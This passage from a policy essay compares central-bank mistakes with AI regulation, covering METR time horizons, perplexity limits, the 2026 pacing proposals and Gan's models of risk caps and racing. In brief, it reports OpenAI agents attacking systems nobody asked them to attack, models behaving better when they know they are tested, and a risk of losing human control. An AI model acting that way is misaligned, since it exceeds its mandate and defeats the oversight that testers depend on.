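Inflation fell to about 3% by June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. This suggests that much of the inflation was temporary after all. Raising interest rates earlier would probably have reduced inflation somewhat, but it could not have prevented shortages or the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Rates could also have risen more slowly, which would have given banks such as Silicon Valley Bank more time to adjust.

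### Does the record favour gradual or forceful action?

| Case | What officials misread | Mistake | Time until they changed course | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1936–37 | The risk of inflation in a weak economy | Too strong | 11 months after the last increase | Output fell by about 10%, probably mostly for other reasons |
| US, 1970s | Spare capacity and the causes of inflation | Too weak against inflation | About a decade | Inflation above 13%, then unemployment above 10% |
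| Euro area, 2008 | How long inflation would last | Too strong | 3 months | Probably small |
| Euro area, 2011 | How long inflation would last | Too strong | 4 months after the second increase | Made a recession somewhat worse |
| US, 2021–22 | How long inflation would last | Too weak at first | 10 months after inflation reached 5% | Inflation of 9%, then strain on banks, but no recession |

The 1970s inflation did much more harm than the table shows. *The Great Inflation* (Bryan, 2024) lists four recessions between 1965 and 1982, along with peacetime wage and price controls.

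These cases include mistakes in both directions, so they do not show that central banks should generally do more or less. The most damaging mistake also took the longest to correct. Part of the reason is that a central bank is more likely to notice an error quickly when a crisis exposes it, as in 2008. The ECB could also reverse its rate increases easily because they were small.

Small steps do not help if a central bank keeps moving in the wrong direction. At the end of the 1960s, officials chose to reduce inflation gradually by keeping unemployment slightly above what they thought was the natural rate. They had misjudged that rate, so the approach could not work.

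The rule based on changes would have worked much better in some of these cases than in others. In the 1970s and in 2021 it would have led to higher interest rates, because it responds to inflation whatever the central bank believes about spare capacity. But it responds to temporary inflation as well as lasting inflation, so it would also have led to a rate increase in July 2008, when inflation was about 2 points above target and unemployment had barely started to rise. In 1936 it would have tended to tighten policy because unemployment was falling, even though it was still very high.

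The rule is also hard to classify as either gradual or forceful. It does not use estimates of the natural rate, but it responds to inflation, which central banks can measure fairly well. When Orphanides and Williams designed it to work in three models of the economy instead of one, its response to inflation became three to five times as strong.

Central banks now face the same problem because of AI. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI boom raises spending now and may raise the economy's capacity later, which makes spare capacity harder to judge. The middle of the estimates it collects is a gain of about 0.5 percentage points a year in productivity growth. If a central bank counts on that gain for six years and it never arrives, the bank will overestimate capacity by about 3%, and Taylor's rule will give an interest rate 1.5 percentage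 points too low. If the bank expects no gain and there is one, the rate will be too high.

Aldasoro and colleagues suggest a gradual approach that depends on incoming data. This is sensible as long as the central bank decides what data would show that its estimate of capacity was wrong. Officials in the 1970s had that evidence in rising inflation, but explained it away.

### The mistakes that nobody remembers

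Historians study famous errors, and a decision usually becomes a famous error only if something bad follows it. In the 1990s economists misjudged the natural rate of unemployment much as they had in the 1970s, except that it was now falling instead of rising. Orphanides and Williams think the Fed might have caused deflation if it had followed the estimates of the time. But Greenspan's Fed put little weight on them, so the misreading did little harm and rarely appears on lists of errors.

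Successes are even easier to miss, because if a central bank raises interest rates early and inflation stays low, the increase may look unnecessary. Romer and Romer point out that Volcker and William McChesney Martin, two largely successful Fed chairmen, both had great faith in monetary policy. But these examples also leave out confident officials who failed.

A list of errors also does not show how often officials tried each approach. Suppose a central bank responds gradually 90 times and forcefully 10 times, and historians later find six serious errors among the gradual responses and four among the forceful ones. Forceful policy failed in 40% of cases and gradual policy in about 7%, even though the list contains more gradual errors. Central banks usually move in small steps, so some of their worst mistakes would involve small steps even if small steps were generally wise.

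Learning only from the last famous error can help cause the next one. The ECB in 2008 was trying to avoid a repeat of the 1970s, and the Fed in 2021 was trying to avoid another decade of inflation below its target. A fairer test would select decisions based on what officials knew at the time, then compare how different responses turned out. The comparison of the two halves of Mississippi in 1930 came close to this.

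## How far do these lessons carry over to AI?

Central banks have steered economies for more than a century. They get new figures every month and can adjust their main instrument whenever they meet. An AI regulator would start with little experience, poor data and largely untested instruments. Some of these differences strengthen the case for a gradual response, and others for a forceful one.

### Seven differences

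| | Central bank | AI regulator | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past episodes | Many recessions and panics in many countries | Almost none | A gradual response |
| Data | Monthly figures on agreed measures | Occasional tests and no agreed measure | A gradual response to any single result |
| Speed of feedback | Slow, but the economy also changes slowly | Slow, while models change within months | A forceful response that starts early |
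| Reversibility | It can undo a rate change at its next meeting | It can lift a delay, but nobody can recall published weights | Force before irreversible releases, gradualism for laws that are hard to repeal |
| Target | Usually inflation of about 2% | No agreement on how much risk is acceptable | A gradual response, except to harms that almost everyone wants to prevent |
| Information | Examiners can demand a bank's books | Developers hold most of it | Forceful disclosure rules |
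| Rivals abroad | It controls its own currency | Foreign developers can carry on | A gradual response alone, a forceful one with other countries |

Lack of experience makes the effect of a rule hard to estimate, so Brainard's formula implies that regulators should scale back their response further. Noisy tests are a reason to react less to any one result, whether it is alarming or reassuring.

When a central bank makes a small policy mistake, the economy is usually much the same a few months later, and the bank can adjust its policy again. Frontier AI changes far more between decisions, so a regulator that plans to correct its mistakes gradually may fall further behind with each adjustment.

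The information problem is worse than in banking, and disclosure can solve only part of it. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, points out that although regulated companies always know more than their regulators, AI developers are still learning what their own systems can do. Rules that require developers to list and manage their risks assume that the developers know what those risks are. Howell counted 767 uses of the word "risk" in the EU's AI Act, which mentions uncertainty only in the legal sense.

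Developers often keep private what they do know. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, unusual access to data on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish the assessment's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, to avoid helping competitors. That is an understandable reason not to publish the evidence, but it would be a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator.

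Banking gives some reason to think that countries can keep strict rules despite foreign competition. Nathan Barnard, who has studied how central banks test whether banks could survive a severe downturn, said on the podcast *Pigeon Hour* that banks do seem to move business to countries with looser rules. Yet all the major central banks adopted strict tests, and Barnard found no sign that countries were competing to loosen them. AI may be harder, because strict bank rules protect a country's own financial system even if its neighbours are lax, while a country that restrains its AI developers is still exposed to models built elsewhere.

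Adding up the rows of the table would repeat Broughel's mistake of counting scenarios as if they mattered equally. Reversibility may outweigh everything else in a decision about publishing model weights, while most of the reasons for a gradual response hardly matter for a reporting rule that takes companies a few hours a month.

### What a time horizon measures

The nearest thing AI has to an inflation rate is probably the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) of METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method:

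1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks that take people two hours several times faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can work alone. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

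*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

Measurement is getting harder as models improve. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks. When METR (2026) expanded those tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take more than 8 hours, and had to estimate the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's result as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A central bank with equally imprecise data might know only that inflation was between 1% and 12%.

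The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An AI regulator should therefore rely more on how fast horizons are growing than on how long they are, much as Orphanides and Williams advised central banks to watch changes in unemployment.

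Even a reliable trend does not show how quickly the danger is growing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Without equal steps, we can't tell whether one improvement is twice as large as another.

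The tasks also favour what models do best. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can easily train models. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest.

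*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Performance also varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

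Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong. The gap is less reassuring for a regulator, because some dangerous work resembles METR's tasks more than it resembles ordinary office work. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer system knows at once whether the attempt worked.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models can also show signs of knowing they are being tested, and they behave better when they do.

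### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model first learns by guessing the next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then test it on text it has not seen:

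loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower is better for both measures. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

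Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in many existing rules, because a model gets the same score even if a company trained it with less computing power.

Four days into December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and several objections. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit:

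- **It misses half of training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.
- **It is easy to game.** Each company also tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company is not comparable with 0.8 at another.
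- **It could push developers in a worse direction.** If a rule capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. A limit at that level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so a regulator could enforce a limit perfectly and still not know what the models just inside it could do.

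Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with published weights, those at a fixed perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models, so a cap might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, which would have strong reason to put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

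Central bankers have met this problem before. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. Perplexity would probably be more useful if regulators combined it with tests of the finished model and the outside evaluators Kaplan suggests placing inside companies.

### What happens during an 18-month delay

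If time horizons double at a steady rate, they grow during a delay by:

2^(length of delay / doubling time)

If a rule takes 18 months to start and horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times before the rule takes effect, making them 32 times longer. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work for a person.

That figure depends heavily on the doubling time, which has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025.

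| Doubling time | Growth in horizons over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 210 days | 6 times |
| 135 days | 17 times |
| 3.6 months | 32 times |

Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month figure could put growth anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold. If a cap on perplexity really did halve the pace, growth would be about sixfold.

The extrapolation assumes that progress will neither speed up nor slow down, but it could do either. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is now doing some of the research. The published horizons also exclude the more capable models that companies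 use internally.

A horizon 32 times longer also doesn't mean 32 times as much danger, because the danger might barely change for a year and then jump when models gain one particular ability. But whichever row of the table is right, a rule written for today's models will probably be out of date by the time it takes effect. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting the most urgent parts of a rule take effect immediately or, as Winter and Bullock propose, by letting an agency update the rule's thresholds.

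### Forecasters have usually been too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting political questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

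Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. It seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

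Other scorecards give different results. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had helped write, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, four of which overestimated AI, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd's evidence is better for judging what a regulator would hear from a typical panel of experts.

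Underestimates do the most damage when a regulator uses them to decide how long it can wait. Suppose it wants a rule in effect before horizons are ten times as long as today's, and the rule takes 18 months to put in place. If the regulator expects horizons to double every 7 months, it will think it has 23 months and may spend the first 5 gathering more evidence. If they actually double every 3.6 months, they will be ten times as long after only 12 months. The rule would be late even if the regulator began at once. After a 5-month wait, it would take effect when horizons are more than 80 times as long as today's.

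Waiting for proof has a similar drawback. At the current doubling time, the models examined in a year-long study have horizons about a tenth as long as those of the models in use when the study appears. A finding of no harm is therefore only weak evidence about the newer models.

A consistent underestimate is a bias rather than random error, so a regulator should correct the forecast and then respond in full to the corrected one. It is hard to know how much to correct, because forecasters learn too. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after 2025. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. But in November METR reported a similar figure, 27 hours, though on different tasks. A regulator that kept adding a large correction for past mistakes could end up with forecasts that are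 too high.

These were also mostly forecasts of what models could do, not of their effects. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. The forecasting record is therefore a good reason to prepare early, but it does not show that people have underestimated the harm.

### Should AI have its own central bank?

Barnard suggests regulating AI through institutions like central banks, with technical experts who are independent of the government of the day and can act quickly in a crisis. These institutions could require AI companies to pass tests like those banks face. One test might check whether a developer's safeguards would still hold if someone stole its model. Barnard also thinks large quantities of computing power are easy enough to spot that governments could use them to influence AI companies, as central banks use lending to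 influence banks.

The strongest reason for such a body is speed. If an agency can change a threshold in a month, horizons will grow by about 21% in the meantime, rather than 32-fold over 18 months. Expert staff would also be better able to judge whether a drop in perplexity or a surprising test result meant anything.

Central bank independence is harder to copy. Legislatures can leave interest rates to unelected officials because they have given those officials a target, and anyone can check the inflation figures. An independent AI regulator without an agreed target would have to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept for how much innovation, which is a political choice. A legislature could start by giving the agency a narrow task, such as keeping models from helping people make pathogens, and widen it later. Independence and expertise also don't guarantee prompt action. Silicon Valley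 Bank's supervisors had both and were still slow to act.

Barnard thinks the comparison is imperfect. Such an institution might fail if AI began to improve itself rapidly and beyond anyone's control. Barnard also thinks financial laws passed after crises have mostly been good, while those passed at other times have a poor record. That is worrying for AI, because the first real crisis might be too severe to learn from. Aaron doubts that Congress would write a good law at all.

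A deeper objection is that AI may not respond to rules in the orderly way that central banking models assume. Hugo Roger Paz's *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* argues that in a complex system a small rule can have a very large effect and a large rule hardly any. A rule for one kind of product may move the harm to another kind that officials watch less closely. Companies may also redesign or relabel their products to fit a lower-risk legal category, so that compliance rises while the harm stays the same.

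This is a good argument against applying Brainard's formula mechanically, because the formula assumes that half the policy has half the effect. It is a weaker argument against learning from central banks, since an economy is a complex system too, as the bank panics of the 1930s showed.

Paz wants regulators to map how companies, users and rules affect one another, simulate a policy before adopting it, and revise it as they learn. Simulations would be most useful for finding ways companies might evade a rule, and less useful for predicting how much harm the rule would prevent, because there is so little past data to check them against. A regulator that can't predict the size of a rule's effect should not assume that a small rule is a safe experiment. It should decide in advance what to measure, including in places the rule does not cover, and how soon it will change the rule if the harm has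 only moved elsewhere.

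## What would a forceful slowdown of AI have to achieve?

Slowing AI down makes it safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the danger and no rival overtakes them in the meantime. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for pacing, or deliberately slowing AI progress. The economist Li Gan then worked out when such a policy could succeed in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). According to Gan, success depends mostly on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that.

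### The proposals of 2026

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

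A week later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published four options for the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe them as tentative:

- **A pause.** Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
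- **Minimum compute shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, for example. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly everything the safety share produced.
- **Older models for AI research.** Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
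- **A monthly risk cap.** Independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government requires it to stay below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The second option would be a drastic change. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that one frontier company's accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Requiring at least 70% to go to serving customers would more than double their share.

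*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them.

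*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for a law. One would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

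OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. It applies Pachocki's idea of agreed limits measured by perplexity to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

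The waiting periods would delay AI by much less than Amodei wants. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week training delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because its other research continues. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model. But if a fully informed regulator would want a delay of a year or two, both waiting periods are gradual responses.

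### Two promises that may conflict

In Gan's model, a regulator promises to cap the *hazard rate*, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. It also promises that each stage of AI development will arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline exists because rivals could catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

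The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control. Companies put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. The hazard rate is:

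hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of training a stronger one) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Safety research adds to the stock of knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous. Each addition of about 0.69 halves the hazard. Whether the regulator can keep both promises then depends on a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap.
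2. Bringing it down to the cap takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, and it was as productive as Gan assumes, each halving would take just over 2.9 months. The work would take at least 17.2 months.
4. There are 30 months available, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

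If it were only half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could keep both promises.

Halving the cap requires only one more halving of the hazard, which takes about three more months of research. By the same arithmetic, a cap ten times as strict would raise the required productivity from 0.57 to 0.90. If a closer rival limited the regulator to six months of delay, the required productivity would be 0.72.

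All of these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and none of the important inputs was measured. The assumed productivity of safety research is an especially indirect estimate. The Project judged that a well-enforced risk cap would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive the research would have to be to produce it. The 0.57 is a fraction of that productivity, so it also depends on the Project's guess.

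Many experts also think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put it at 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 13% instead of 75% and the cap stayed the same, about seven months of all-out safety research would be enough, and the required productivity would fall to about 0.25.

### Learning first, then catching up

The 17.2 months are a minimum, because a company that put everything into safety research could not develop anything. Gan therefore looks for a policy that leaves room for both safety research and development, called "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models get no more capable. The company then follows its original development schedule, exactly a year late.

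This is possible because computing power keeps growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so after a year the company has four times as much. Research that would have taken 50% of its computing power then takes only 12.5%, and the company can put the rest into safety.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy would work. At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services, because the services improve so fast that most of their value comes later. That may be worthwhile for society, but a company could hardly survive that long without customers unless someone else funded it.

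Better evidence would reduce customers' losses under the policy. A regulator that could rule out productivity below the assumed level could shorten the initial learning period to 7.5 months and leave 39% of computing power for customers afterward. Customers would then lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, although the risk would still be about 8%.

What companies do with their computing power matters at least as much as how long they delay development. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed. In every row but the first, development follows its original path a year late. Gan gives all the figures except the 57%, which follows from the same formula.

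| What companies do during the year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| There is no delay | 75% |
| Use all their computing power to serve customers | 57% |
| Keep the usual 5% in safety research | 40% |
| Also move the 50% for capability research into safety | 15% |
| Put everything into safety research | 9% |
| Put everything into safety research, and afterward all that development and its schedule can spare | 2% |

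The 40% was Gan's starting judgment, so it does not confirm anything. The differences between the rows are more informative. The easiest pause to enforce, in which all computing power is used to serve customers, loses most of the benefit of the delay.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what the waiting periods would achieve, assuming the delays Lifland estimates work like a pause of the same length at the start, with the usual 5% in safety research. A 60-to-90-day wait would then lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to between 60% and 64%, and a 14-day wait to about 72%.

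In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the beginning, because the first model is the least dangerous one to live with and whatever researchers learn protects against all the later ones. About three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. From about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would do more harm than good, because the model in use during the pause would already be so dangerous.

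Amodei's point about weak models in 2023 suggests a reason to start later, since researchers may learn more from stronger models. Gan tests a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge is useless by the end. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which would cut the risk by 48 percentage points, but pausing at once would still cut it by 45. A regulator unsure about the timing would lose little by starting early in either version.

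### Fixing the risk or fixing the date

In 1974 Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, compared two ways of controlling an activity when its costs are uncertain. A pollution tax fixes what a factory pays per ton but leaves the amount it pollutes uncertain, while a pollution limit fixes the amount but leaves the factory's cost of complying uncertain. Economists call this choice "prices versus quantities". Gan sees the same contrast in the pacing proposals, since each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain.

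A monthly risk cap holds the level of danger fixed, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets the cap so that it delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed. At half that productivity the delay would be 25 months, and at a quarter it would be 52. Altman and Brockman's limits would probably work similarly, because companies would have to wait at each one until they had adequate safeguards.

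By contrast, a pause of fixed length, minimum compute shares and a rule about older models fix the dates but leave the danger uncertain. Amodei's waiting period does too, although it would become more like a risk cap if an agency kept extending it until a model seemed safe.

A rule that fixes the dates can even increase the danger. If safety research achieved nothing, a slowdown would only give people more months alongside dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a rule about older models would raise it by about 17. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by about 5 points, because companies would have more computing power when they resumed and would pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But that result assumes that faster steps are no more dangerous than slow ones, and many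 people fear that computing power built up during a pause would lead to a reckless rush afterward.

The better kind of rule depends on which failure would be worse. A regulator that feared losing control of AI more than losing the lead would hold the risk to a fixed level and accept an uncertain delay. One that expected the rival to be far more reckless would have a reason to fix the length of the delay instead, since a catastrophe abroad could harm everyone. If the regulator cannot be sure of keeping its promises about both risk and delay, it should decide in advance which one it would break. Otherwise it will have to choose while a rival is catching up and companies are pressing it to relax the cap.

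A monthly cap also allows more danger than it seems to. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. Under Gan's slightly looser cap, it could reach 77%. The learn-then-replay policy does much better only because its hazard stays far below the cap for most of the period. A regulator could avoid this problem by capping companies' total risk over the whole period instead of their monthly risk.

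### Would rivals wait?

Gan's first model treats the rival as a fixed limit of 12 months, but real rivals respond to what others do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through the same takeoff period. If they race, they take 18 months. If one rule bound them all and served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Each company races because it could win the whole prize for finishing first, while the others share the danger its speed adds.

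In this model, if one company slows down on its own, the others slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than under a common rule. Gan therefore expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits could still make each AI model safer.

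*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In its model of two companies, pacing means that the company behind always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. At moderate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both be stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. A government might then achieve a lot by making everyone expect restraint, much as a central bank can by making people expect low inflation.

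AI companies that have committed large sums to rapid growth will find it expensive to slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But the paper also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

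A leading country's 12-month lead may also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers two countries that both stop improving their models while their computing power keeps growing. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to match the leader's models. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap between their models had not changed. Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating about twice as fast as they did at the start.

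Slowing the follower's own research would lengthen its catch-up time. Lifland and colleagues argue that even a purely American slowdown would slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods. With less to copy, they would make slower progress. The size of this effect depends on how much they rely on copying, and a slowdown would give them a strong reason to rely on it less.

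### Stop the car?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that slowing AI development is not enough and that it needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that you can hardly see your hand. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading the November essay. "You need to stop the car!" he writes. Even if Anthropic trained six more generations of models before losing control, and made no progress during a 14-day wait for each, the waits would delay the loss of control by only 84 days.

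Häggström's car in fog and Draghi's dark room seem to support opposite policies because the car is already moving fast, while the person in the room is standing still. Tiny steps are safe for the person, but slowing the car slightly still leaves it heading for the edge. AI development is closer to the car. But the analogy leaves out other developers, and stopping doesn't by itself reduce the uncertainty. In Gan's model, a stop helps mainly because people do safety research in the meantime.

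Lifland also wants to stop, but as part of a plan. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

Lifland's position differs from Amodei's mainly because Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, whereas Amodei thinks a year or two could make a big difference. In Gan's terms, they disagree about the productivity of safety research. If productivity is a quarter of the assumed value, meeting the cap takes at least 69 months of all-out work. No country has a lead that long, so an international agreement would be necessary. If productivity is close to the assumed value, a single country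 might meet the cap with its existing lead. An early pause would have some value in both cases, but Lifland's plan relies on other countries treating the pause as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to overtake.

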